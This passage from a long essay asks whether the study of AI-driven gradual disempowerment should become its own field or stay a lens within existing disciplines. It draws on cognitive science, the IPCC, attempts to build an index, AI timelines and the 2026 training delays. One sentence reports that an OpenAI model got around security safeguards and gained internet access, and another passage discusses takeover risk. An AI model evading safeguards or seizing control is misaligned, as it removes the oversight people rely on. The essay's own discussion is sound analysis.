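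The arrangement produced experiments that no university could have run alone, but it left Meta with considerable power. The academics relied on Meta's staff to tell them what data existed. Michael Wagner, whom the project appointed as an independent observer, trusted the published results but called the arrangement "independence by permission". In 2024 another group reported that Meta had temporarily changed its algorithm to limit misinformation during part of the study, which made the results harder to interpret.

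An older American example handles funding better. In 1980 the Environmental Protection Agency and the car industry set up the Health Effects Institute to study pollution and agreed to share its costs equally. Scientists independent of both choose the projects, and the institute publishes the results whichever side they help. In the 1990s industry groups disputed two large studies linking air pollution to early deaths. The institute had a separate team reanalyse the original data, and in 2000 the team largely confirmed the findings. A similar institute for AI could draw half its budget from a levy on AI companies, which would make it harder for any one company to stop paying when it disliked a result.

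Researchers could also gain a legal right to data. Since October 2025, European Union rules have let approved researchers request internal data from very large online platforms and search engines to study risks to society. An equivalent rule for research on gradual disempowerment would have to cover AI that businesses use among themselves. Business customers would object to outsiders reading their records, but the study of towns would need only the number of tasks by area and type of work.

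## A field of its own or a lens within existing disciplines

An institute could fund research on gradual disempowerment without deciding whether the subject should be a field of its own or a lens within existing disciplines. The subject could become a field with its own journal, doctorates and jobs, as neuroscience did in the second half of the twentieth century. It could also be a lens, a question that researchers study within their existing disciplines. Economists, sociologists and historians all study inequality this way, and hardly any university has a department for it.

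### The case for a field

David Duvenaud has made the most direct call for a new field. After the Vancouver workshop, he told the Schwartz Reisman Institute that people from different disciplines needed to find the relevant expertise, work out where they disagreed and "begin building a new field of research."

The case for a separate field starts from Kulveit and colleagues' claim that the danger lies in the links between the economy, the state and culture. But one of these links may matter far more than the others. That could be the link between the economy and the state, which political economists already study, many of them in departments of economics or political science.

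The case also depends on the claim that disciplines don't pay people to study such links. Some of the best evidence comes from a 2016 article in *Nature* by Lindell Bromham, Russell Dinnage and Xia Hua, who examined 18,476 proposals submitted to a large Australian Research Council programme over five years. Applicants had labelled each proposal with the fields it belonged to, and the team measured how far apart those fields were. A proposal that combined economics with econometrics would score low, while one that combined economics, computer science and anthropology would score high. The higher the score, the less likely the council was to fund the proposal, even after the team controlled for the main field, the number of collaborators and the type of university. A proposal on gradual disempowerment would score high, though the study can't show whether high-scoring proposals did worse because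 assessors were prejudiced or because the proposals were weaker.

A later British study is more encouraging. In 2021 Ye Sun and colleagues analysed 44,419 grants that the UK's research councils had awarded between 2006 and 2018. Researchers whose grants crossed disciplines at first published work with less impact than similar specialists did, but won more funding in the long run. The data include only people who had won grants, so they can't show how many others gave up.

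Even if both claims are true, they show a need for paid posts, and a new field is only one way to create them. It may be slow, because universities usually hire for subjects that already have courses and journals. In an online comment, Duvenaud called gradual disempowerment "much less shovel-ready as a discipline" than research on AI systems that might turn against people. A funder who offered money for a new field today might struggle to find enough projects ready to start.

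### The case for a lens

Existing disciplines have most of the methods and data this research needs. Political scientists, for example, can use V-Dem, a University of Gothenburg project in which thousands of experts rate countries on hundreds of aspects of democracy. Existing disciplines also have standing with policymakers. A finance ministry that wants advice on tax asks economists, and is unlikely to read a new journal with a few hundred subscribers.

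Supporters of a lens can also argue that a separate field risks producing poor work. If only thirty people worked on gradual disempowerment, they would review each other's papers and hire each other's students, and they could miss a mistake that an outsider would see at once. For instance, a psychologist would probably have questioned Sahoo's use of a study of short-term memory.

Specialists aren't necessarily lenient, though. In an experiment at an American medical school, reported in 2016, Kevin Boudreau and colleagues randomly assigned research proposals to 142 assessors. The assessors gave lower scores to proposals closer to their own expertise. People in a small field may therefore be strict about what they know well, and their mistakes are more likely to concern something none of them has studied.

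Old disciplines can be insular too. A study by Marion Fourcade, Etienne Ollion and Yann Algan covered the leading American journal in each of economics, political science and sociology from 2000 to 2009. About 40% of citations in the *American Economic Review* went to 25 top economics journals, but only 0.8% went to the top 25 in political science and 0.3% to the top 25 in sociology. The other two disciplines cited economics more often, with 4.1% of citations in the political science journal and 2.3% in the sociology journal going to the economics journals.

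Economists have since become somewhat more open. In 2020 Joshua Angrist and colleagues found that economists were increasingly likely to cite other social sciences, and that researchers in other disciplines were citing economics more, especially its empirical work. But studying gradual disempowerment within existing disciplines would work only if researchers in each discipline read the others' findings.

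Another weakness of the lens approach is that a discipline can ignore the question. Duvenaud complained to Rob Wiblin that economists tend to run models that end with machines making workers more productive, and to treat anything beyond that as unimaginable. He said he hoped his own amateur analysis would provoke sociologists, historians and economists into doing a better one. So although he has called for a new field, he would also welcome work within existing disciplines, and the two can develop together.

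### How psychology came to dominate cognitive science

Cognitive science is an example of several disciplines setting up a new field. Its founders wanted to study how the mind works by drawing on psychology, AI, linguistics, neuroscience, philosophy and anthropology. They started a journal in 1977 and incorporated a society in 1979.

Forty years later, *What happened to cognitive science?* (Núñez, Allen and colleagues, 2019) assessed the result with four measures: where authors in the field's main journal worked, which other journals it was linked to by citations, what subjects faculty in cognitive science departments had trained in, and what undergraduates had to study.

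Núñez and colleagues concluded that cognitive science had never combined its disciplines into a coherent field and that psychology had largely absorbed it. In the 1,020 articles published in its main journal since 2000, more than half of the authors' affiliations were in psychology, compared with 8.5% in computer science, 7% in neuroscience, 3% in philosophy and 1% in anthropology. The number of journals linked to that journal by citations fell by 23% between 2000 and 2014. Universities also disagreed widely about what a degree in cognitive science should contain.

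Their critics mostly accepted the imbalance but disputed that the field had failed. Gentner (2019), in *Cognitive Science Is and Should Be Pluralistic*, asked two of the founders whether they had wanted a single integrated theory, and both said no. Allan Collins replied that they had only noticed several disciplines working on related issues and thought a shared journal would be good. Gentner compares the field to people who speak different languages and gather to solve a common problem. Each learns one or two of the others' languages, and nobody expects a new common language.

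Other replies attacked the measures. Schunn (2019), in *What Should Cognitive Science Look Like?*, pointed out that the citation analysis used a method that can only sort journals into a branching tree. This method was bound to misrepresent a field that draws on several disciplines, which should look more like a web. He also defended the differences between departments. A department with limited money can't be strong in everything, and if every department specialised in neuroscience, a cut in neuroscience funding would damage them all.

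Coltheart (2023), in *Psychology is – and should be – central to cognitive science*, objected that an author's department identifies her employer rather than the disciplines her work draws on, so he read all 131 papers that cognitive science's main journal published in 2021. He also argued that psychology should be at the centre of the field. For example, linguists and anthropologists who look for features common to all languages are studying language, and their work becomes cognitive science only if it reveals something about mental processes.

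Applied to gradual disempowerment, Coltheart's argument would put the disciplines that study influence, mainly political science and sociology, at the centre. An economist and a computer scientist could spend years measuring which tasks AI performs without finding out whether anyone had lost influence.

One discipline can come to dominate an interdisciplinary field without anyone planning it, as psychology did in cognitive science. Two of the four founders of the journal Cognitive Science came from AI, and the other two were psychologists who leaned towards AI. Gentner found that psychologists wrote about a quarter of the papers in a sample from 1978 and over half in one from 2008. According to figures she cites, the share of submissions whose authors listed AI or computer science fell from 25.3% in the early 2000s to 11.6% in the late 2010s.

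Psychology dominates cognitive science partly because it has more researchers. Bender (2019), in *The Value of Diversity in Cognitive Science*, estimates that potential contributors from psychology outnumber those from anthropology by ten or a hundred to one, and editors can only choose from the papers they receive. Psychology's standards of evidence also play a part. Gentner complains that reviewers kept asking for experiments on people, even when a paper contained a good computer simulation. A discipline owns a question when it supplies most of the papers and sets the standards of evidence, and this happened in a field that six disciplines were meant to share.

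Computer scientists would be well placed to dominate a new field of gradual disempowerment. NeurIPS alone received more than 20,000 papers in 2025, and AI researchers already had the largest share of places at the post-AGI workshops. If computer scientists did most of the reviewing, they might expect every paper to include an experiment on a model, and historians would have trouble getting published.

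Editors can resist this. The Cognitive Science Society's second journal, *Topics in Cognitive Science*, seeks out work outside the mainstream, and its editors have to ensure a range of perspectives. Bender found anthropological ideas or methods in 13 of its first 42 collections of articles. Gentner recommends review boards that include every discipline involved. A new journal could adopt both practices from its first issue, before any group was large enough to object.

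Cognitive science also changed the disciplines that joined it. Gentner says it made psychology far more interesting, because psychologists could now propose theories of what goes on inside the mind and build detailed computer models of it. If a field devoted to gradual disempowerment had a similar effect on economics, the field would be worth having even if it never became coherent.

### Climate research and the power of a common unit

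Climate researchers organized their work differently. Two United Nations bodies set up the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) in 1988. Its volunteers come from many disciplines and assess published research. The panel has no departments and does no research of its own. One working group covers the physical climate, another the effects on people and nature, and a third ways to cut emissions.

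In climate research, shared scenarios connect the work of different disciplines. Economists, demographers and energy modellers describe several possible futures, with different populations, incomes and policies, and estimate the emissions in each. Climate modellers estimate the temperatures those emissions would produce. Agronomists, ecologists and others then estimate how those temperatures would affect harvests, forests or health. An agronomist can use an economist's results without learning economics because both use the same scenarios and temperature scale.

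The IPCC's review is also strong. For its 2021 report on the physical climate, 234 authors cited more than 14,000 publications and addressed over 78,000 comments. But when Andreas Bjurström and Merritt Polk examined the references in the IPCC's 2001 report, they found that the natural sciences dominated overall and economics dominated the social sciences.

Economics has had its greatest influence through models that weigh the costs and benefits of cutting emissions. The best known is DICE, which William Nordhaus developed from around 1990 and which helped to win him a Nobel prize in 2018. It converts all the harm from climate change into lost income. In the 2016 version, warming of T degrees Celsius reduces world output by a fraction

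D = 0.00236 × T².

Three degrees of warming therefore cost 2.1% of output, and six degrees cost 8.5%. If the economy grew by 2% a year for 80 years, it would be almost five times as large, so even after six degrees of warming people would be much richer than today. The model then calculates which policy has the best balance of costs and benefits. In 2016 that policy allowed about 3.5 degrees of warming by 2100.

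Critics attacked both the equation and the values behind it. The economist Robert Pindyck wrote in 2013 that we can learn "very little" from such models, partly because nobody has good evidence about the damage from extreme warming. Estimates of the damage also depended on the expert's discipline. When Nordhaus surveyed 19 experts in 1994, the natural scientists' estimates were 20 to 30 times as high as those of mainstream economists. Nordhaus also gave less weight to people in the future, discounting their welfare by 1.5% a year, so harm to someone a century from now counted about 23% as much as the same harm today. The British government's Stern Review of 2006 used a rate of 0.1%, so the future harm counted about 90% as much.

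A good defence of these models is that governments without an estimate of the harm may act as if it were zero. In 2007 an American court rejected new fuel economy rules partly because the government had assigned no value to lower carbon emissions. From 2010 the US government averaged results from DICE and two similar models to put a price on a ton of carbon dioxide, at first about $21, and used that price to judge regulations. An explicit model also lets critics change one assumption and see how the results change. In 2020 Martin Hänsel and colleagues updated DICE's climate science and damage estimates, used a range of experts' views on discounting, and found that the United Nations targets could be the best policy even by the model's own method. The best policy in Nordhaus's own later version also allowed considerably less warming than before.

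DICE had more influence over the American carbon price than over the world's temperature targets. In 2015, governments agreed in Paris to keep warming well below two degrees, a stricter limit than DICE then recommended. They had heard from climate scientists, ecologists and low-lying island states and, unlike DICE, could consider concerns without expressing each one as a share of income.

A model of gradual disempowerment could give economics the same kind of power. Suppose automation raises average income by 20% while some measure of people's influence falls by 30%. Society comes out 5 points ahead if a point of influence counts for half a point of income, but 10 points behind if the two count equally. Whoever chooses this exchange rate largely decides the policy, and studying wages doesn't qualify an economist to choose it for everyone else.

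### Shared problems and measures without new departments

The IPCC could be a model for a middle course, in which researchers stay in their disciplines but agree on a few common problems and ways to measure them. It would be premature to create a similar body for gradual disempowerment, because there is too little published research for hundreds of people to assess, but researchers could agree on shared measures much earlier.

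Several disciplines could use the share of government revenue that citizens could withhold as a common measure. Economists could estimate it from tax records, political scientists could test whether governments respond less to citizens where it is low, and complex-systems scientists could use both results to estimate how strongly the two are linked. Without a common measure, one discipline might study income tax, another union membership and the third a hypothetical quantity between 0 and 1, and all three could be right without learning anything from each other.

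Researchers from different disciplines would first have to agree on terms. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) treats the disempowerment that Kulveit and colleagues describe as similar to its own idea of "loss of control". It notes that the AI company xAI also uses that phrase, but measures it through tendencies such as deception and flattery in its models. If a chatbot stopped flattering people, the problem would look solved by that measure, even if citizens kept losing influence over their government.

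### Attempts to build an index

The most ambitious proposal is the Gradual Disempowerment Index, which would track how much influence people are losing over time. In August 2025 Duvenaud told Rob Wiblin that his co-author Deger Turan was trying to create it with some other people. Duvenaud warned that this is very hard, because it requires defining what it means for a group to want something, then asking what would have happened if the group had wanted something else. No published version seems to have appeared by October 2026.

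Raymond Douglas has said that a set of indicators is the project he most wishes he could work on, though he isn't trying to. He wants the set to allow for things that matter but are hard to measure. He wants indicators partly because regulators need something definite to refer to. He doubts that regulation can prevent gradual disempowerment in the long run but thinks it is crucial in the short run.

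*Tracking AI Influence*, a website inspired by the gradual disempowerment argument, collects news and indicators of AI's role in the economy, culture and other parts of society. *The AI Power Disparity Index* proposes a combined measure of how power is distributed among the groups that build AI or are affected by it. Both could be useful, but a rise in AI's role isn't the same as a fall in people's influence, and power could shift from one AI company to another without affecting citizens.

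In *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency*, published by the research organisation RAND, Moon and Boudreaux (2026) come closer to measuring influence itself, though they say no widely accepted measure exists. They use social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups turn individual preferences into decisions. A coalition is decisive if its members can settle a decision when they agree, and a decisive coalition is minimal if it needs every member. They propose tracking how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who is in them.

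A board of five that decides by majority shows how this works. Any three members form a minimal coalition, so there are always ten such coalitions. The table shows what happens as AI systems take over seats.

| Members of the board | Coalitions of people only | Mixed coalitions | Coalitions of AI systems only |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 people, 1 AI system | 4 | 6 | 0 |
| 3 people, 2 AI systems | 1 | 9 | 0 |
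| 2 people, 3 AI systems | 0 | 9 | 1 |
| 1 person, 4 AI systems | 0 | 6 | 4 |

The number and size of the minimal coalitions stay the same as AI systems take seats, so in this case the loss is visible only in the coalitions' membership. When an AI system takes the first seat, people lose six of the ten coalitions in which they could decide without AI. Once AI systems hold three seats, they can outvote the people every time.

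Real influence is harder to see than votes. Five people might hold every seat on a board but choose between two options that an AI system has picked from a list of twenty. Moon and Boudreaux call this agenda control and include it among the ways people lose influence, but an observer would have to know about the eighteen missing options to detect it. The board might also approve whatever the AI recommends. *A few quick thoughts on measuring disempowerment* suggests testing for this by sending human overseers some decisions they ought to reject and counting how many they let through. One reader replied that overseers may also spot a mistake and do nothing, for example because they worry about legal liability. A better test would therefore continue until somebody actually stopped the decision.

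### How a poor index could mislead

The easiest things to measure are often the least informative. Many proposed measures count how much people use AI, but use can increase whether people are gaining power or losing it. The same post suggests adding interviews with the people involved. *Who's in Charge?* studied individuals' situations partly because this was feasible. However, an index built mainly from such data would miss people whose AI advisers serve them well but whose representatives ignore them.

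How to judge some cases depends on values as well as facts. Researchers of women's empowerment face the same difficulty. If a husband's income means his wife doesn't have to combine childcare with further study, one person will say he has relieved her of a burden and another that she now depends on him. More data about the couple won't settle which description an index should use.

A single score can also hide a loss. Suppose people's economic influence falls from 60 to 20 on some scale while their political influence rises from 60 to 100. The average stays at 60, but the square root of the product falls from 60 to about 45, which reveals the loss. The United Nations made a similar change to its Human Development Index in 2010, partly so that a country couldn't fully make up for poor health with high income. But any formula for a single score requires an exchange rate between the parts, which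 is the problem DICE had. Publishing the parts separately would avoid this, though newspapers and ministers would find them harder to use.

Governments could manipulate an index too. The World Bank used to rank countries by how easy their rules made it to do business, and governments came to treat their rank as a goal. The Bank ended the ranking in 2021 after investigators found that staff had improperly altered the data. One edition ranked China 78th when it should have been 85th. A disempowerment index would be even more tempting to alter. A government that wanted less interference from its citizens could keep the official number of human decision-makers constant while leaving them fewer decisions to make.

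Researchers could test an index on historical data before relying on it. Duvenaud is working on a related idea with several people, including Alec Radford, who helped create the first GPT models. They are training a language model only on text from before about 1930, then checking how well it predicts later headlines. Duvenaud thinks headlines may be more revealing than a figure such as the employment rate, which might turn out to be the wrong thing to measure.

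An index needs a similar test, and the British aristocracy would make a good case. Falling grain prices began to reduce many landowners' rents in the 1870s, about 40 years before the House of Lords lost its veto in 1911. An index that counted only formal powers would have shown no decline until then, and would probably give today's citizens too little warning as well.

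## Whether a field can form in time

An index of human influence would help only if people could still reverse the losses it recorded. Gradual disempowerment is by definition eventually irreversible, but losses can be hard to reverse in different ways, and some kinds of influence would become impossible to recover long before others.

### Costly, blocked or impossible

Some losses can be undone, but only slowly and at great expense. In the 1980s the US government made Fogbank, a classified material for nuclear warheads. When it needed more in the 2000s, it had few records of the process, and most of the people who understood it had left. Relearning it took years and cost about $69 million. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of*, Margaret Mitchell fears that nobody may be left who can repair an AI system that fails. She has also warned that automation erodes supervisors'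 skills. Workplace skills will probably be the first thing to become slow and expensive to recover, because a company can lose them in one generation of staff without anyone passing a law.

A loss of influence is politically blocked when it could feasibly be reversed but the people with the power to reverse it don't want to. Louisiana had about 130,000 registered black voters in 1896. In 1898 it adopted a new constitution with literacy and property tests for voting, and by 1904 only about 1,300 were registered. The people excluded couldn't vote to repeal the tests, and most black citizens there stayed off the rolls until the federal government intervened in the 1960s. The loss of control over taxes and AI regulation might be the first to become politically blocked, once a few companies supplied much of a government's revenue. If every government depended on AI companies, there would be no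 independent government to intervene.

Finally, a loss can be physically impossible to reverse, however many people want to. Christiano describes an AI takeover as a situation in which anyone trying to stop the AI systems would be as ineffective as a private citizen trying to stop the US military. Without a takeover, control over armed force would probably be among the last things people lost, since for some time they could still interrupt the supply of fuel and spare parts. Small cultural losses can become permanent much sooner, as when the last speaker of an unrecorded dialect dies.

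One kind of loss can also turn into another. If a tax office no longer has staff who can work without AI, ministers may refuse to switch the AI off, even though retraining people would only cost money.

### The Collingridge dilemma

In *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), David Collingridge described what is now called the Collingridge dilemma. People can easily change a technology while it is new, but they can't yet foresee its effects. By the time they know the effects, industries and habits have grown up around it, and changing it is slow and expensive.

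Recognizing a danger early isn't enough to prevent it. American companies began to sell leaded petrol in 1923, and public health experts warned about lead poisoning within two years, but the United States didn't ban it for ordinary road vehicles until 1996. The experts were right, but they couldn't prove how much harm small amounts of lead would do, and for decades scientists paid by the industry did much of the research. Kulveit and colleagues have likewise given an early warning that nobody can yet confirm or refute with measurements.

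Gradual disempowerment is harder to correct late than leaded petrol was. Parents who wanted lead out of petrol in the 1970s still had votes, jobs and money to spend. People who discover late that they have lost influence will have less of it left to reverse the loss.

Collingridge advised governments to prefer decisions they could easily correct. A tax authority that adopts AI could limit each AI contract to three years and keep enough trained staff to do its most important work by hand for a month. Researchers could help design such precautions without first agreeing on how likely gradual disempowerment is.

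### How fast researchers move

An American doctorate in economics or political science usually takes about six years. The US National Science Foundation aims to decide most grant applications within six months, and the European Research Council takes closer to a year. Glenn Ellison found in 2002 that leading economics journals took about two years to review and accept a paper, up from six to nine months around 1970. Political science journals tend to be quicker, but a paper that needs several rounds of revision can still take more than a year. Economists circulate drafts long before publication, so the delay matters less to readers than to young researchers, who need publications to get jobs.

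Academic fields take decades to form. The psychologist George Miller dated the birth of cognitive science to a meeting at MIT in September 1956. Its journal appeared 21 years later, and in 1986 the University of California, San Diego, opened what most histories count as the first department.

Researchers moved much faster during the COVID-19 pandemic. Chinese scientists published the virus's genome in January 2020. British doctors enrolled the first patient in the RECOVERY trial on 19 March, and by 16 June they had announced that dexamethasone, a cheap steroid, cut deaths among patients on ventilators by about a third. That spring the Centre for Economic Policy Research started *Covid Economics*, whose editors vetted papers in days instead of sending them out for months of review.

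Much of the hurried work was poor. Two officials at the US Food and Drug Administration examined trials of COVID-19 treatments and found that only about 5% of the trial arms were both randomised and large enough to give a clear answer. In May 2020 *The Lancet* published a study, supposedly of 96,000 patients, that linked hydroxychloroquine to a higher risk of death. Within days, the World Health Organization suspended its trial of the drug. Two weeks after the study was published, three of its four authors retracted it because the company that supplied the data wouldn't let independent reviewers see them.

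The RECOVERY team could start quickly because Britain already had the hospitals and doctors, and because the trial's main outcome, death within 28 days, was unambiguous. Many economists and political scientists already have the skills to study gradual disempowerment, but they have no outcome as clear as that. Agreeing on one might save more time than recruiting more researchers.

### Forecasts that support opposite plans

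The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, predicts some of the earliest dates for advanced AI. On 10 November 2026, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) predicted a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 unless there is a substantial deliberate slowdown. By "superhuman" they mean that a company would rather rely on the AI alone than on the world's best human researchers working without AI. They also gave a 35–65% chance that AI will be able to do all white-collar work before 2028. They published in a hurry and warned that their modelling might contain errors.

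Their main evidence came from METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems and had spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, METR found that Anthropic's models had been improving 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they had before, and that AI accounted for perhaps 80% of the increase. By itself, AI would then have made progress about 1.7 times as fast, since

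1 + 0.8 × 0.9 = 1.72.

That figure is uncertain. Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, points out that METR's estimate of the total speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on the analysis, and falls to 1.4 when it includes other companies' models. If the total were 1.4 and AI's share were still 80%, AI would account for a speed-up of only 1.32. Outsiders can't check much of this because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that the researchers found most informative.

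The group's forecasts have also moved a lot. In April, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) reported that Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers had moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reported dates that were only slightly earlier. Even the most aggressive August forecast gave less than a 4% chance to the speed-up that the group inferred from METR's report three months later.

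The experts surveyed for the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) expect a much longer wait. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that AGI exists. If that happens, the median date is 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039. Multiplying these figures gives a rough overall chance of 20% by 2039 and 40% by 2050. The panel's definition of AGI is demanding, since the AI must outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation at no more than five times the cost. The experts answered in April and May, before METR's study.

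OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sets a target of March 2028 for an automated AI researcher that works under human supervision. The date is a goal rather than a forecast, and meeting it wouldn't show that AI could replace a judge or a tax inspector.

Ramez Naam doubts the early dates. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, he argues that data on real work inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing far shorter tasks than such forecasts imply, and that the gap has been growing. 80,000 Hours' *Shrinking AGI timelines* reviews five groups of forecasters and finds none of them especially reliable. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, Zvi puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 somewhat below half. He warns equally against plans that depend on AI arriving after 2027 and plans that would fail if it did.

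### A doctoral student who starts in 2027

Suppose a student begins a doctorate on gradual disempowerment in 2027 and finishes in 2033. If she submits her first paper in 2032, a leading economics journal might accept it in 2034. She might get tenure around 2040, and a doctoral student she took on that year would finish in 2046.

If AI can do all white-collar work by the end of 2027, a doctoral student who starts that September will have studied for only four months. On OpenAI's timetable, the automated researcher arrives in March 2028, her seventh month. If AGI arrives in 2050, she will have had 17 years after her doctorate to publish, teach and advise governments, and her first doctoral student will have had four years after theirs.

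But even once AI can replace people, they keep their influence until companies and governments adopt it. Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton, thinks this will take decades. His keynote, published as *What will be left for us to work on?* (AI as Normal Technology, 2026), distinguishes four stages: better models, products built on them, early use of those products, and the reorganisation of work around them. Factory owners gained little from simply replacing a steam engine with an electric one, and they took about 40 years to learn to put power wherever the work was and rearrange the factory to suit. Narayanan thinks this last stage has hardly begun for AI, even in software engineering.

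The table combines both forecasts with two speeds of adoption. The five-year figure is invented.

| AI can do nearly all cognitive work | Adoption takes 5 years | Adoption takes 40 years |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | End of 2032, months before she finishes | 2067, 34 years after she finishes |
| 2050 | 2055, 22 years after she finishes | 2090, 57 years after she finishes |

In this example, the speed of adoption changes the date by 35 years, and the choice of forecast changes it by about 22. Whether a field can form in time therefore depends at least as much on how organisations adopt technology as on progress inside AI companies. Economists, sociologists and historians know how to study such adoption.

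AI may spread faster than electricity did. People had to redesign factories to use electricity, but AI that could do all white-collar work could plan much of its own adoption, and new companies could start without human staff. Narayanan himself makes an exception for a sharp break such as recursive self-improvement, in which AI builds better versions of itself. People could also lose leverage well before adoption is complete, because an employer who could replace strikers with AI next month can already resist their demands.

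Christiano is far more worried about the near future. In lectures in November 2026 he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, and meaningful risk even in the next six to 12 months. He thought the odds would be about even if companies built AI as quickly and easily as they could. He acknowledged that he had no quantitative model behind such numbers. He was also describing systems that seize control, which gradual disempowerment doesn't require. If he is right about the next year, no new field could form in time, and a political scientist who wanted to help would do better working on how governments could agree to slow down. But much of the risk he describes comes later, and research that takes one or two years could still inform the response to it.

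### Should people leave the research to AI?

Some alignment researchers would leave most of this work until more capable AI can do it better. AI can already help with parts of it. In 2023, Fabrizio Gilardi and colleagues found that ChatGPT classified political texts more accurately than online workers on most tasks, at about a thirtieth of the price. In 2024, Luke Hewitt and colleagues had GPT-4 predict the results of 70 American survey experiments, and its predictions correlated at 0.85 with the actual effects. Newer models presumably do better.

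These results are less useful for the hardest questions about gradual disempowerment. GPT-4 predicted how Americans would respond to messages in a society much like the one in its training data. An AI system would have no more data than human researchers do on a society that doesn't need its people. METR's study of Anthropic has a similar limit because much of its evidence, as Lorica notes, came from tasks with clear answers. Researchers have no such answer to check against when they ask whether a government would have ignored a protest ten years ago.

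Some parts of social research also can't go much faster. Suppose reading, coding data and writing take up half of a six-year project, and AI does them ten times as fast. The project still takes 3.3 years, because interviews, negotiating access to records and waiting for events take three. A study that follows towns for five years after a large employer replaces its workers will take five years however good the software is.

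So far, people also direct most of the work. In OpenAI's figures for its own researchers, people intervened at least once in over half of the successful agent tasks that would take a person four to eight hours, and high-level planning was only a tiny part of the agents' output. OpenAI says people still set its research priorities. That may change, since Fortune (2026) describes the automated researcher planned for 2028 as a system that could set its own research questions.

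Whoever sets the aims of research done by AI could decide its results. A company that owned the best AI system for this research might never ask it whether the public should own part of the company. The AI would also need a definition of influence, which people should agree on before handing over the analysis. A public research council could publish the questions and measures, give them to AI systems from several companies, and have people check a sample of the work.

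Even excellent advice from a future AI might also come too late for people to act on it.

### Quicker than a department

A tenured political scientist who already studies oil states could start studying AI revenue next term if somebody paid for a replacement to teach her classes. Economists have used short courses to change direction before. In 1994 the Russell Sage Foundation began a two-week summer institute that introduced doctoral students to behavioural economics, long before most departments taught it. A similar course could show political scientists what current AI can do and teach AI researchers how to use tax records.

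Commissioned reviews are also fairly quick. A 2017 study found that medical reviews took 67 weeks on average from registration to publication, and the Stern Review of climate economics took about 15 months. A funder could ask for something much smaller. For example, a historian, an economist and a sociologist could spend six months collecting what scholars know about groups that governments stopped needing, such as the samurai.

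Collecting baseline data is the most urgent task, because researchers in 2036 can't go back and survey the officials of 2026. In 1958 Charles David Keeling began measuring carbon dioxide on a Hawaiian volcano, before most people saw any reason to, and his record became some of the best-known evidence about the climate. Scientists later used air trapped in ice to extend it into the past, but nothing similar preserves how often officials overrule a computer's recommendation. According to CBS News, indicators of how much work people are handing to AI are a first step. Researchers could also add a few questions to existing annual surveys, asking officials how often they reject AI advice and whether their office could work for a week without it. Even if gradual disempowerment never happens, the data would be useful for studying ordinary automation.

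In an adversarial collaboration, researchers who disagree design a study together and agree in advance what would change their minds. People can organise structured disagreements quickly. Hadshar and the Forecasting Research Institute describe a related event, a 2022 tournament in which 169 forecasters debated existential risks for four months, trying both to predict accurately and to persuade each other. Such debates don't always produce agreement. In 2023 the institute brought together people worried about AI and sceptics for about eight weeks, and at the end the worried group's median estimate of an AI catastrophe by 2100 was still 20%, compared with 0.12% for the sceptics. The participants did learn which events would most change each other's minds. Jedlička and Kulveit could do the same for strikes by agreeing in advance which disputes to follow and for how long.

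### Do the slowdowns of 2026 buy useful time?

On 30 November 2026, Dario Amodei announced that Anthropic had delayed the first stage of training its next AI model until at least January. He also promised that, as an experiment, the company would wait 14 days after training each model that "advances the frontier" before using it to improve later ones (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*). OpenAI had delayed training its most powerful models in September, after one of them got around security safeguards and gained internet access.

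These delays are short by academic standards. *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (UA.News, 2026) reports that Anthropic's delay is at least six weeks, about 2% of a six-year doctorate. If Anthropic released four frontier models a year, a 14-day wait for each would add up to eight weeks. The company could extend the delay if it isn't satisfied with its progress on security by January, but smaller-scale research continues in the meantime.

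Restrictions on one model can also push work towards others. After OpenAI tightened security around its Astra model in August, the computing power used for reinforcement learning on models of that class fell by 59% in a week, but increased use on other models offset about 85% of the fall. Lifland (2026) argues in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown and probably an international agreement. A slowdown that long would give a doctoral student time to finish, but neither company's delay is nearly long enough.

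A pause in training would not stop businesses from adopting existing AI, so gradual disempowerment could continue throughout. But a long pause would give social scientists an unusual opportunity to see how much influence people lose through adoption alone, because the models would stay roughly constant.

Amodei wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that "we must make wise use of the time we gain." Anthropic is using its delay to move engineers to safety and security, which makes sense for the risks it has in mind. Social scientists could use a six-week pause only if they had prepared for it. A team with a finished questionnaire, ethical approval and a list of willing government offices could complete a round of baseline interviews. A team that started when the pause was announced would probably still be waiting for approval when training resumed.
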